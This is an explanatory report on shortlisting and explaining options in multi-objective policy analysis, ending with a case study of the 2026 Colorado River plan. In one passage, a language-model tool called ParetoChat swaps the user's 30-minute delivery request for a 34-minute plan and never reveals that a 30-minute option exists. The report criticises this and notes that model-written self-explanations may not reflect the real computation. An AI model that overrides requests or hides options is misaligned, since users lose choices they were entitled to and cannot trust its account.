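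The axioms only show what can go wrong, so Boehmer and Wittmann also tested the measures on 19 standard problems with two or three objectives, keeping 5, 10 or 25 per cent of the options. Judged by directed coverage, the shortlists from the other two measures were typically more than 50 per cent worse than the best possible. Directed coverage also had weaknesses. In one group of problems, when it kept 25 per cent of the options, the worst-represented option was on average almost five times as far from the nearest kept one as it needed to be. The average quality of the kept options differed much less, by about 7 per cent at most. The choice of measure therefore mainly affects which trade-offs the official sees.

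Measuring the distance between options raises the problem of scale again. Chomicki and colleagues describe a student who compares universities by percentile rank and financial support. A plain distance treats one dollar of support as equal to one percentile, so differences in support far outweigh differences in rank. Another method keeps the options that together dominate the most others, which makes the units irrelevant. But the shortlist then depends on which bad options are included, so an analyst could promote a favourite by adding dozens of slightly worse copies of it.

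### Letting the official steer

All these methods fix the rule before the official has seen what is possible. In interactive methods, the program shows an option, the official reacts, and the program searches again. Ceyhan reviews the main types. With a reference-point method, the official sets a target for each objective and the program looks for a non-dominated option close to those targets. With NIMBUS, the official looks at one option and marks which objectives should improve, which should stay the same and which may get worse. NAUTILUS starts from a deliberately poor option and moves towards the Pareto front, so the official sees improvements first and faces the unavoidable sacrifices later.

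ParetoChat puts a language model between the user and the search program. The model turns the user's ordinary sentences into weights, targets or limits, and a conventional solver finds the option. After seeing the €9,000 delivery plan, the user in the example asks for a delivery time of around 30 minutes. A 30-minute plan exists, at €100,000, but the tool offers one that takes 34 minutes and costs €25,000. Ceyhan justifies this by citing the user's earlier request for balance. The user may have wanted that, but never learns that a 30-minute plan exists. In a trial on real courier assignments, Ceyhan also found errors in how the model translated requests into settings. Ceyhan recommends showing users the settings so that they can correct them, and officials should insist on this.

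It is simpler to ask the official which of two plans they prefer. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (Quadt, Čule and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses the answers to build a decision tree, a branching set of yes-or-no questions such as "Is the jobs score at least 50?" The tree sorts the plans into groups, which the program ranks by how well they fit the answers so far. The program then searches for more plans in the top group and chooses the next pair so that the answer will be informative. Many earlier methods stored the preferences in a form that nobody could read, but a minister could look at this tree, see that the program will now ignore every plan with a jobs score below 50, and object.

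Quadt and colleagues tested the method with simulated decision-makers, who answered four rounds of questions, with one question per objective in each round. It was better than two rival methods at finding the plan the decision-maker liked most, although the rest of its final list was slightly worse. They stopped at five objectives, which required 20 comparisons, because people cannot validly compare whole options on more than five. A real minister would be less consistent than a formula and might delegate some of the comparisons.

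Researchers disagree about when decision-makers should state their weights. Barnett and colleagues want people to state them before the search, because this makes priorities open and keeps users accountable for them. Quadt and colleagues warn that preferences stated in advance can be misleading when the decision-maker knows little about the problem. A council that sets its weights first may ask for something far too expensive, but if it waits, it may pick a favourite and then find weights to justify it. It can guard against both risks by recording its opening weights, changing them as it learns, and keeping every version. Some politicians will dislike having such a record because, as Coyle noted, a compromise may depend on nobody having spelled out the objective.

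### How to read a parallel-axis chart

A parallel-axis chart is a common way to look at many options at once. It has one vertical axis for each objective, and each option is a line that crosses every axis at its score. The four options above would make four lines across axes for cost, jobs, emissions and fairness. C's line would be flat because C scores 60 on every objective.

The reader should first check that up means better on every axis. If cost is shown in euros, the worst plans may be at the top of the cost axis and the best at the top of the next. Once the directions agree, one option dominates another if its line is never below the other's and is above it on at least one axis.

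Li, Zhen and Yao (2017) explain in *How to Read Many-Objective Solution Sets in Parallel Coordinates* that two objectives on neighbouring axes do not conflict at all if no lines cross between them, and conflict heavily if many do. Between cost and jobs, four of the six possible pairs of lines cross. Between emissions and fairness only one pair does, so those two objectives mostly improve together.

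But the chart shows only how neighbouring axes relate. The sharpest conflict in the example is between cost and emissions, where five of the six pairs of lines would cross if the axes were side by side, but the jobs axis between them hides it. With twelve objectives, any one chart shows only 11 of the 66 pairs of objectives. Whoever orders the axes therefore decides which conflicts are visible, so an adviser should show at least one other order, with the most disputed objectives side by side.

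Li and colleagues also show that two different sets of options can produce identical charts when lines meet on an axis. B and C both score 60 on emissions, and without colours or labels nobody can tell which of them goes on to 60 for fairness and which to 40. Large sets also cause clutter, since 765 lines make a grey band. In *ParetoLens*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue for interactive charts, which let the user filter the options and look at the same set from several angles, as the public can with the web tool for the Colorado River. However, they developed their software with optimisation specialists, and it would probably need simplifying for a minister. Filtering also removes options from view, and an official who hides every line below 50 on fairness may later forget having set that threshold.

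### Who should make the cut

No method of cutting is neutral. Chomicki and colleagues prove that for every non-dominated option, some scoring rule ranks it first and never marks an option down for improving. For C, one such rule judges each option by its worst score. Removing a non-dominated option therefore rules out what someone with coherent values would choose, so the shortlist already contains a judgement about values when it reaches the official.

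Removing dominated options is safer only if the list of objectives is complete. In the bus example, the longer diesel routes that the city ruled out might have been the only plan to reach two villages with no bus, but the comparison didn't include access for unserved villages.

Still, there are good reasons to let analysts cut the list. Someone has to cut it, because no minister will read 157 options, let alone 765. Analysts know which differences between options are smaller than the forecast error, and they can apply one rule to every option. A minister who controls the shortlist can fill it with weak alternatives to a favourite.

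But analysts who cut options can shape a decision without meaning to, and voters cannot remove them. If an analyst drops option C, an official who then chooses between A, B and D appears to have made the decision, although the analyst has already made an important part of it. The official is unlikely to notice, because each of the three remaining options can come with an accurate and complete explanation.

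It is probably best for the official to approve the rule and for the analysts to apply it. Once the official has agreed the objectives, analysts can remove dominated options on their own authority. The official needs to approve weights, minimums, any decision to drop or merge objectives, and the choice between measures such as uniformity and coverage. Few ministers will want a technical explanation of these measures, but they can say whether they would rather see the most contrasting plans or the most typical ones.

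The shortlist should then come with a short account of how the analysts made it: how many options each step removed, who chose the rule, and which excluded option came closest to staying. For the four options, it could read:

> We kept only the best plan on each objective. This removed C, which scores 60 on everything. If the other three objectives count equally, D is best when cost has less than 25 per cent of the weight, C between 25 and 40 per cent, and A above 40 per cent.

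That note takes less than half a minute to read and lets the official ask for C to be restored. When hundreds of options are excluded, the analysts cannot describe each one, but they can name the best option that each rule removed. They can also rerun the selection under two or three other rules to see which options appear every time. If an option appears under only one rule, the official should know what that rule is and who chose it.

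## Choosing the kind of explanation

An official who has a shortlist will next want to know why its options scored as they did. Analysts can produce several kinds of explanation, and the best choice depends on what the official is asking. No kind has a strong enough record to be the obvious default. In 2023, Amarasinghe and colleagues found no study that had properly shown that any method improved results when real staff used it for real policy work.

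### Contribution scores

Contribution scores divide a result among the factors that produced it. The best known are Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way for a group to share its joint winnings. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) used them to unite several methods of explaining AI predictions under the name SHAP. The borrowers' spreadsheet in Chromik and colleagues' lending experiment contained scores of this type.

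Suppose a city wants more bus passengers and is considering two measures, bus lanes and traffic lights that turn green for any bus in a bus lane. A simulation predicts 10,000 extra passengers a day from the lanes alone and none from the lights alone, since there would be no bus lanes. With both, it predicts 30,000. To calculate the scores, a program introduces the measures one at a time, in every possible order, and records how many passengers each one adds.

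| Order | Lanes add | Lights add |
|---|---|---|
| Lanes, then lights | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Lights, then lanes | 30,000 | 0 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 20,000 | 10,000 |

For any number of inputs d, the score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [s! × (d − s − 1)! / d!] × [v(S + i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S of the other inputs, including the empty group. S contains s inputs, v(S) is the result with only those inputs present, and v(S + i) is the result after i is added. The fraction is the chance that the inputs in S, and no others, come before i in a random order. With two measures, both fractions are ½, so the lanes score ½ × 10,000 + ½ × 30,000 = 20,000.

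Shapley proved that no other formula meets four conditions. The scores must add up to the total, inputs that always add the same amount must score the same, and an input that never adds anything must score zero. If an analyst adds two results together, each input's scores must add up too. These conditions are sensible for sharing money, but a mayor has to choose what to build, and the scores don't show the fact she most needs, that the lights do nothing without the lanes. If she reads that the lights contribute 10,000 passengers and buys only them, she will gain no passengers. The scores also don't show what she would lose by cutting one measure from the full package, which is 20,000 passengers for the lights and all 30,000 for the lanes.

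Three cities with quite different choices to make could all receive the same scores of 20,000 and 10,000:

| City | Lanes alone | Lights alone | Both | What the lights are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights need lanes | 10,000 | 0 | 30,000 | Nothing without the lanes |
| Measures work separately | 20,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 in any case |
| Lights duplicate lanes | 30,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | Nothing once the lanes exist |

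This happens because the Shapley formula divides every interaction equally among the inputs involved, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains. In the first city, the two measures together bring 20,000 more passengers than the sum of their separate effects, and the formula credits each measure with half of these. One remedy, which *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes, is to give interactions their own scores. The mayor would then see 10,000 for the lanes, 0 for the lights and an extra 20,000 for the combination. With many measures, the list of combinations gets long, so an adviser would have to show only those with the largest scores.

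Contribution scores also depend on a starting point, which in this example is a city with neither measure. If the city has already built the lanes, the lights get credit for all of the remaining 20,000 passengers and the lanes for none, although the simulation is the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026) show the same effect in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with a formula that multiplies two inputs, and they want anyone who publishes such scores to state the starting point.

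The analyst must also define what it means for an input to be absent. A program can replace a high diesel price with an average one, but if the oil price stays high, the resulting future is hardly plausible. The analyst can instead restrict the calculation to plausible combinations of inputs. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches give the same scores only if the inputs are independent, which prices rarely are.

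Exact scores are hard to calculate for large analyses because each extra input doubles the number of groups. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 inputs. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), the problem is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method stays fast as the number of inputs grows. Programs therefore usually estimate the scores from a sample, for example of random orders, so small differences between scores may be due to chance.

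### Why this option, and what would change the advice

A contrastive explanation compares the recommended option with a particular rival. It needs only the scores and the weights. Of the four options in the earlier example, A scored 90 on cost, 40 on jobs, 30 on emissions and 50 on fairness, while C scored 60 on everything. With half the weight on cost and the rest shared equally, A beats C by 65 to 60. An adviser could explain this to the official as follows:

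> A is 30 points better than C on cost, which is worth 15 points after weighting. It is worse on jobs, emissions and fairness, which together take away 10.

The answer depends on which option A is compared with. Option D scored 50, so A leads it by 15 points, three times its lead over C. The main sacrifice in choosing A also changes, because D is 60 points better on emissions. Comparing a recommendation only with a weak rival makes it look stronger than it is, so it is safer for an adviser to compare it with the runner-up and any option the official asks about.

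A counterfactual explanation usually gives the smallest change that would have altered the result. There are at least three candidates for A and C. C would win if the official gave cost less than 40 per cent of the weight, if A's cost score fell below 80, or if C's jobs score rose above 90. It is hard to say which change is smallest, because a point of weight is not comparable to a point on the jobs score. The changes also call for different responses. The official can reconsider the weight, the analysts can check how firm the cost forecast is, and C's designers can look for more jobs. Amarasinghe and colleagues warn that a simple counterfactual may describe a change that nobody can make. This matters less for a policy choice, since the official may want to watch for a change in the price of diesel even if they can't control it.

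Testing a change in the weights takes little computation, because the forecasts stay the same and the program only has to redo the final arithmetic. Testing a change in an assumption requires new simulations and perhaps a new search. If diesel became twice as expensive, the best plan might be one that the optimiser discarded, or never generated, at the old price. "Would electric buses still beat diesel buses?" is therefore easier to answer than "What would the program recommend now?", and an adviser who has answered only the first question should say so.

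Neither kind of explanation covers how the simulation produced its forecasts. For example, the answer to "Why A and not C?" uses A's score of 90 on cost without justifying it.

### Rules and small trees that imitate the analysis

A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate a complicated one. An analyst runs the complicated model many times, records the inputs and outputs, and has a program look for a few rules or a small decision tree that reproduces the results. Planners have searched simulated futures of the Colorado River for such rules. The rules or tree cover the whole analysis and are short enough for an official to remember, but they lose some accuracy.

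A simple rule can agree with the simulation in most futures and still miss many of the exceptions. Electric buses came out ahead in 460 of the 500 futures in the bus study, so the rule "electric buses always win" agrees with the simulation 92 per cent of the time, but it is useless because it misses all 40 exceptions. Suppose a program finds a better rule, that diesel wins if diesel stays cheap and batteries stay expensive. It applies to 35 futures, and diesel wins in 30 of them. The rule is wrong about the other five and about ten more where diesel wins for some other reason, so it agrees with the simulation 97 per cent of the time but still misses a quarter of the exceptions. A tree with dozens of questions might reproduce all 500 results, but few officials could follow it, and it might be wrong about a new future. The adviser should report how many exceptions the rule catches as well as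 the overall agreement.

A short decision tree is sometimes inaccurate because of the program that built it. CART, a standard method from 1984, chooses its questions by rules of thumb instead of searching for the best whole tree. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, says that newer programs can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. An adviser may want to ask which program the analysts used before accepting that a short tree has to be inaccurate.

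A surrogate can also match a model's outputs while relying on different factors. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts for the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS might rely only on factors correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. That would not make the scores fair, but anyone correcting them would need to know which factors to change.

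A local surrogate approximates the model only near one case, such as next year's expected prices, where a few straight-line relationships may be accurate enough. An official who applies it to an oil crisis will probably be misled.

Engineers also use the word "surrogate" for a fast stand-in for a slow simulation, which can cause confusion. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) points out that these stand-ins are often opaque themselves, and that an explanation of one describes the stand-in, not the simulation. The type of stand-in also limits what an explanation can reveal. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) proves that contribution scores from a linear model, which adds up the weighted inputs, cannot show an interaction. A linear stand-in would therefore hide the connection between the lanes and the lights before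 any scores were calculated.

### Which inputs and behaviours drive the conflict

The methods so far can explain a single score or recommendation, but the official may also want to know why two objectives conflict. Palar and colleagues describe how to find out by calculating contribution scores separately for each objective and comparing their signs. An input that improves one objective and worsens another contributes to the conflict.

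Suppose the city has tested a larger set of bus plans, which on average cost €46 million a year, emit 7,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and give a journey of 33 minutes. The electric plan costs €52 million, emits 3,000 tonnes and takes 34 minutes. Its scores might look like this:

| Feature of the electric plan | Cost | Carbon dioxide | Journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery power | +€9 million | −3,600 tonnes | No change |
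| Present timetable | −€2 million | −300 tonnes | +2 minutes |
| Present routes | −€1 million | −100 tonnes | −1 minute |
| Difference from the average plan | +€6 million | −4,000 tonnes | +1 minute |

Battery power causes the conflict between cost and carbon. A council that knows this can look for cheaper batteries or a national grant without changing the timetable.

Palar and colleagues add that designers should push an input as far as possible if it improves both objectives. That advice is too strong for policy. The present timetable improves both cost and carbon, and an even sparser one would presumably improve them further, but passengers would wait longer. The present routes improve all three objectives, but those objectives don't include access for the two unserved villages.

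An explanation has to show the direction of each effect. *An Automated Framework for Aero-Structural Shape Optimization* (2026) applies SHAP to the design of steel arches, with three shape variables, an aerodynamic objective and a structural one. One variable accounts for 34.1 per cent of the total contribution to the aerodynamic objective and 39.6 per cent for the structural one. These percentages are calculated from the sizes of the scores without their signs, so they show that the variable matters to both objectives but not whether changing it improves one while worsening the other. An official who receives a chart of "importance" should ask for a version that shows whether each effect is positive or negative.

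Knowing which inputs matter most can shorten a discussion, even without knowing whether each one raises or lowers an objective. *When the implementation matters more than the algorithm* (2026) analyses a building design with 22 inputs and three objectives. It uses total-effect Sobol indices, which measure how much of an objective's variation involves a given input, alone or in combination with others. Natural ventilation had an index of 0.61 for one objective, while five inputs had no measurable effect on any objective. The trade-off depended mainly on three decisions that a client could discuss in an afternoon: whether to use natural ventilation, how high to set the window sills and how dense to make the middle rows of shading. The indices describe a fast approximation of the building simulation, so their accuracy depends on how closely it matches the simulation.

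Some programs learn by trial and error what to do in each situation, as a traffic-light controller might, instead of producing a fixed plan. This is reinforcement learning, and researchers call the result a policy, which officials may confuse with government policy. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) present a method for finding out which of a policy's behaviours serve which objective. They record the trained program at work, cut the recordings into short segments and group similar segments. They then train a smaller program to imitate the recordings, and retrain it several times, leaving out a different group each time. If results on an objective get worse when a group is left out, the behaviour in that group probably served that objective.

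The researchers tested this on simulated robots. One had to balance speed against saving energy, with equal weight on each. Leaving out its small, slow hops raised its speed score by 34 per cent and lowered its energy-saving score by 15 per cent. Leaving out a group of longer strides lowered the speed score by 29 per cent and raised the energy-saving score by 11 per cent. So the hops saved energy and the strides provided speed. A four-legged robot had to cover distance in two directions at right angles. Removing its diagonal runs cut each score by about 13 or 14 per cent, so those runs served both goals.

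A transport department could use the same method to find out whether holding buses at stops makes the service more regular or merely slower. It would first need to check how closely the imitation matches the original. In the speed test, the small program trained on all the recordings was already 10 per cent slower than the original. Each behaviour also needs its own round of training, and somebody has to watch the recordings to see what each group contains. Rajapakse and colleagues warn that when every objective gets worse, the behaviour may have helped with all of them, or the remaining recordings may have been poor training material.

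### Prose and data stories

Few officials want a table of signed contributions, so an adviser may ask a language model to turn one into prose. In *Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning*, Chao, Yang and colleagues (2026) calculated SHAP values for a model that predicts Boston house prices, then had a language model turn them into short stories with an "and, but, therefore" structure. Some stories described what would happen if a fact about the house changed, and others explained why the model did not predict a different price. About three-quarters of respondents rated the stories as more comprehensible, but a comprehensible story can still be misleading.

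A story about the city's two measures might go like this:

> Bus lanes would bring 20,000 passengers a day and priority lights would bring 10,000. But the city can afford only one measure this year, and the lights are cheaper, so it should start with them.

Both numbers match the Shapley values, but following the advice would bring no passengers. The scores didn't show how the measures work together, and the explanation used "therefore" to present them as a reason for action. A model that received the predictions for each measure alone and for both together could have written a better explanation. An adviser should supply those predictions and print them next to the text. Fixed sentences with blanks for the numbers are duller to read, but they prevent a program from inventing a reason.

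Asking a language model to explain its own recommendation is riskier, even if it writes out its reasoning step by step before answering. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that such text may give a plausible reason without being tied to the computation that produced the answer. The adviser should therefore tell the official whether the model was describing results someone else had calculated or explaining its own advice.

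Chao and colleagues designed their method to hide sensitive data and details of the model. This is reasonable when the data describe individual patients or taxpayers. In a comparison of public policies, however, it could hide information an opponent would need to challenge the analysis, such as the weights, which there is rarely a good reason to keep secret.

### Should officials accept only models they can read?

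Rudin wants people to use readable models, never opaque ones, for high-stakes decisions. In the 2018 article she argues that an explanation that agrees with a model 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the user can't tell when. She also rejects the assumption that readable models are less accurate, because she finds that simple and complicated models often perform about equally well when the data are meaningful facts in a table. Her best-known example is a list of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, that predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS.

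Complexity also causes practical problems. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. If each entry has a 1 per cent chance of being mistyped, independently of the others, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one error. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges have to consider that separately, and Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing. Anyone could see the omission in a list of three rules. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent. Being able to read the models helped far more, because it exposed data errors and false assumptions.

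Her 2025 article explains why accurate simple models should exist. For many datasets, a large number of different models are about equally good, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Random variation in outcomes makes this more common, because no model can predict the random part, so elaborate models lose their advantage. If there are very many good models, some are likely to be small enough to fit on an index card.

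The usual reply is that some problems have no model that is both accurate and readable. Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate image recognition and language, where the right answer involves little chance, as when a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. A short set of rules cannot summarise a thousand consultation responses. Even for tables of data, Amarasinghe and colleagues expect difficulty in government work, where analysts would have to reduce messy records from many agencies to a few simple facts.

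Rudin's argument is hard to apply to simulations. A simulation gives the same result every time it is run with the same settings and the same random numbers, so imitating one is more like recognising a chair than predicting a power failure. Her reasoning about random variation therefore gives no assurance that a short set of rules can match it. Real outcomes do depend on chance, however, and a simple forecast based on years of passenger counts may predict next year's passengers as well as the simulation does. Such a forecast isn't possible for a policy that nobody has tried, because there are no past results to learn from. Some simulations do turn out to have a simple underlying structure, as the building with three main decisions shows.

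Explaining an opaque model afterwards does not settle the dispute between those who put accuracy first and those who object to opaque systems. Hatherley (2025) reviews this dispute in medicine in *Data over dialogue* and concludes that such explanations have helped somewhat but cannot yet resolve it, because some may be useless and others may lead doctors to worse decisions.

Madsen and colleagues are trying to remove the need for a choice, at least for language. Their company, Guide Labs, built a language model called Steerling-8B that passes its computations through a layer of labelled concepts, drawn from a library of over 33,000. A user can trace any passage it produces to the concepts, prompt words and training data that contributed to it. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10 per cent of that of open models of similar size trained with two to sixteen times as much computing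 power. They also found that the penalty for making a model readable stayed fixed as models grew. This weakens the claim that language models have to be opaque, but an official still could not read Steerling-8B as a judge can read three rules. Part of the computation runs outside the labelled concepts, and a list of the concepts behind a memo falls well short of justifying its advice.

Rudin's position is a good starting rule for governments. Analysts should first build the best readable model they can and report how much accuracy it loses. If the loss is small compared with the uncertainty of the forecasts, the official should get the readable model. If the loss is large, the analysts can keep the opaque model for the forecasts and still make the last step readable, because anyone can check how four scores are weighted and added up. That step contains the political judgement, so at least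 that part of the analysis is open to inspection.

### Matching the explanation to the question

*What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, lists six types of explanation for decisions made with AI: the reasons for a decision, who is responsible for it, the data, fairness, safety and performance, and the effects on people. The methods here mainly supply the reasons, and none of them can show who is responsible for an analysis or whether its data were any good. For most of the other types, the official needs records and people to ask.

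| The official's question | Kind of explanation | What to ask for with it |
|---|---|---|
| What produced this score? | Contribution scores | The starting point, and the results for measures alone and together |
| Why this option and not that one? | Contrastive explanation | A comparison with the runner-up |
| What would change the advice? | Counterfactual explanation | Which changes the analysts tested, and whether they searched for new plans |
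| When does the recommended option lose? | Surrogate rules or a small tree | How many of the exceptions the rules miss |
| Why do these two objectives conflict? | Contribution scores for each objective | The direction of each effect, and what nobody measured |
| What is this automatic controller doing, and why? | Retraining without one behaviour | How closely the imitation matches the original |
| Can I have that in plain words? | Prose or a data story | The figures behind it, and who or what calculated them |
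| Can I follow the whole calculation myself? | A readable model | How much accuracy it loses against the best opaque one |

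## A worked case: the Colorado River plan of 2026

In January 2026, the United States Bureau of Reclamation published an analysis that used several of these kinds of explanation, for a decision that affects about 40 million people. The Bureau, part of the Interior Department, runs the two main reservoirs on the Colorado River, Lake Powell and Lake Mead. Its rules for running them date from 2007 and expire in 2026, so it had to compare possible replacements.

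Lake Powell is upstream, behind Glen Canyon Dam. Its water flows through the Grand Canyon to Lake Mead, which supplies Mexico and the Lower Basin states of Arizona, California and Nevada. The Upper Basin states of Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming also have claims on the river. The more water the Bureau holds in the lakes, the less it can deliver to farms and cities. But if Lake Powell drops below 3,490 feet above sea level, its dam can no longer generate electricity, and releasing water may damage the outlets. Planners therefore try to keep the lake above 3,500 feet.

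American water managers measure water in acre-feet. An acre-foot is the volume that covers one acre to a depth of one foot, about 1,233 cubic metres. When the states divided the river in 1922, they assumed it carried 16.4 million acre-feet a year. It now carries about a fifth less.

### Planning without probabilities

The Bureau spent years trying to estimate how likely each outcome was. Its analysts ran a computer model of the river through many possible sequences of flows and counted how often a lake fell too low. The results depended heavily on which sequences they chose, and they could not settle that choice using climate science. In *As #ColoradoRiver negotiations near a critical deadline*, a history of the project written for the Water Education Foundation, Jenkins (2025) reports that one set of projections ranged from under 5 million to over 45 million acre-feet a year.

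The Bureau of Reclamation's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) calls this situation deep uncertainty, meaning that the future is unknown and scientists disagree about how probable each possible future is. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a Californian think tank, did much to develop the method called decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU). Analysts who use it test every option in a wide range of possible futures instead of asking what will probably happen. They rank the options by how well they perform across those futures and look for the conditions in which each one fails.

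The Bureau of Reclamation combined 400 sequences of river flow with three starting conditions for the reservoirs to make 1,200 futures. It simulated each alternative in every future from January 2027 to December 2060. Over those 408 months, one alternative produces 489,600 monthly levels for Lake Powell alone. Other models covered subjects such as fish, electricity and dust. The draft contains more than 100 analyses across 17 "resources", the Bureau's word for subjects ranging from water deliveries to air quality. The final version, the Bureau's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), has four volumes and 37 appendices.

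In this analysis, an alternative's robustness is the share of the 1,200 futures in which it meets a goal. Each goal has a measurement, a threshold, a preferred side of the threshold, and a minimum for how often the measurement must be on that side. For Lake Powell, the Bureau required the monthly level to stay above 3,500 feet in 100 per cent of months. An alternative fails in any future where the lake drops below that level for even one month in 34 years. The Bureau needed outside experts to help set the goals for many of the other resources, and this took three to six meetings per resource.

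The table's results for Lake Powell come from the Bureau of Reclamation's *Hydrologic Resources* (2026). The largest yearly cut in Lake Mead deliveries planned under each alternative comes from the Bureau's *Description of Alternatives* (2026). Flows and cuts are in millions of acre-feet a year.

| Alternative | Futures in which Lake Powell stays above 3,500 feet | Ten-year average flow below which it probably does not | Largest planned cut |
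|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 87% | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 82% | 8.9 | 3.0 |
| Basic Coordination | 25% | 11.7 | 1.48 |
| Supply Driven | 24% | 11.9 | 2.1 |
| No Action | 20% | 11.9 | 0.6 |

The Supply Driven alternative succeeded in 24 per cent of the futures the Bureau tested. That is not the chance that it will work, because the Bureau deliberately included many droughts, and more than three-quarters of its flow sequences contain a decade about as dry as the worst on record or drier. Adding 400 wet futures in which the alternative succeeded would have raised the score to 43 per cent with no change to the river or the rules. The scores are useful for comparing alternatives that faced the same futures.

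Even the ranking depends on the goal. The Bureau also tested whether Lake Powell would stay above 3,525 feet in at least 90 per cent of months. Enhanced Coordination comes first on that test with 85 per cent, and Maximum Operational Flexibility drops to 78. The wide gap between these two and the rest is more dependable, since it remains when the Bureau relaxes the 3,500-foot goal to let the lake spend some months below that level.

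### One sentence from 1,200 futures

A robustness score does not show what makes an alternative fail. To find out, the Bureau used the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), an algorithm that looks for simple limits separating the futures where an alternative succeeds from those where it fails. The usual version can set limits on several variables at once. Its inventors called it patient because it trims away only a thin slice of the futures at a time.

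The Bureau gave PRIM 15 statistics about the river's flow in each future, such as the driest single year, the wettest five years and the driest ten. It had PRIM use only one statistic at a time so that people could read the results. The task then came down to finding a cut-off, in two steps:

1. For each statistic and each alternative, the program tried the value from every one of the 1,200 futures as a cut-off. It kept the one for which the share of correct predictions of success was closest to 90 per cent.
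2. It then compared the statistics and kept the one that best predicted failure, on average across the alternatives.

For the goal of 3,500 feet, the best statistic was the average flow in the driest ten years. The result for the Supply Driven alternative, under which Lake Powell's yearly release depends mainly on the river's flow over the previous three years, comes down to this:

> Lake Powell will probably fall below 3,500 feet at some point if the river's flow averages less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year during a ten-year drought. In the worst ten-year drought on record, from 2012 to 2021, the flow averaged 11.8 million.

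This surrogate has a single rule, and it is a good explanation because an official can remember it, compare it with past events, and use it without believing any particular forecast. It also gives the official a figure to watch. The ten years to 2025 averaged 12.1 million acre-feet, so the river was already close to the cut-off.

The 90 per cent rule applies only to predictions of success. If the driest decade stays above 11.9 million acre-feet, the lake stays above 3,500 feet in about nine futures out of ten. The rule does not fix how often the lake falls when the drought is worse than that, but this can be roughly estimated. If 240 of the 1,200 futures were on the wetter side of the cut-off, the alternative would succeed in about 216 of them. It succeeds in 24 per cent of all futures, or 288, which would leave about 72 successes among the 960 drier ones. It would therefore fail in just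 over 92 per cent of the drier futures, so "probably" is a fair word.

The Bureau is mostly right to say that a finding of this kind does not depend on any one set of futures being correct, but the cut-off does depend on the mix of futures. If the Bureau added 400 wet futures that all succeeded, 616 of the 640 on the wetter side would be successes, or 96 per cent, and the rule would give a lower cut-off. The difference between 11.9 and 11.8 is too small to rely on, so an official would do better to remember that the alternative probably fails in a drought about as bad as the worst on record.

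The sentence also leaves out a good deal that an official needs.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is such a drought? | The method does not estimate this |
| How far would the lake fall, and for how long? | The test does not measure this, and one month just below 3,500 feet counts the same as ten years far below it |
| What would happen to Lake Mead? | The Supply Driven alternative keeps it above 975 feet in 71 or 80 per cent of futures, depending on how the Lower Basin shares the cuts |
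| What would it cost to protect Lake Powell better? | The two alternatives that do so plan for yearly cuts of up to 3 or 4 million acre-feet, compared with 2.1 million |
| Could two moderate problems together cause a failure? | The Bureau looked at one statistic at a time |

The answer about Lake Mead matters most, because someone who read only the sentence about Lake Powell would think the Supply Driven alternative was among the worst, yet one version of it scores highest of all for Lake Mead. The official needs at least a sentence about Lake Mead too, and could ask for one on each of the other resources. There are more than 100 analyses to draw on, so somebody has to decide which few sentences the official will read.

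Looking at one statistic at a time also has a drawback. All 15 describe the river's flow, so the explanation could never include the lakes' starting levels, even though the Bureau varied them. A moderate drought is presumably more dangerous when the lakes are already low. The Interior Department (2026) reported that both lakes had reached record lows by August 2026. An official reading the analysis that month should have asked which of the three starting conditions was closest to the actual lake levels, and what the cut-off was using only the 400 futures that began from it.

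The share of futures in which a policy meets its goals also doesn't show how badly it fails in the others. In *Interactive and Multimetric Robustness Tradeoffs in the Colorado River Basin*, Bonham, Kasprzyk and colleagues (2023) tested 463 policies for cutting deliveries from Lake Mead in 500 futures. Fourteen policies met goals for both lakes and for the average cut in a large share of futures. When the researchers looked at each policy's worst future, they found that five of the 14 allowed yearly cuts about a million acre-feet larger than the others did, which the earlier scores had not shown. The researchers also cite a workshop in which seven of nine water managers changed their choice of policies after seeing results for four objectives instead of two.

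The Bureau still chose the share of futures for its own analysis, because experts could set a suitable goal for each resource and PRIM needs a clear line between success and failure. In the final version, the Bureau added a comparison that includes the average yearly cut.

### The plan that postponed every shortage

An optimiser called Borg generated the 463 policies. The Bureau began exploring it in 2016, after researchers at the University of Colorado connected it to the river model. In 2017, Borg produced a strategy for Lake Mead that outperformed the one the states had negotiated in 2007.

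In one test, the analysts set Borg to make shortages as rare as possible over 30 simulated years. According to Jenkins, the plan it found put off cuts until Lake Mead was too low to release water. Arizona, California and Nevada then lost six million acre-feet all at once, roughly what they use in a year.

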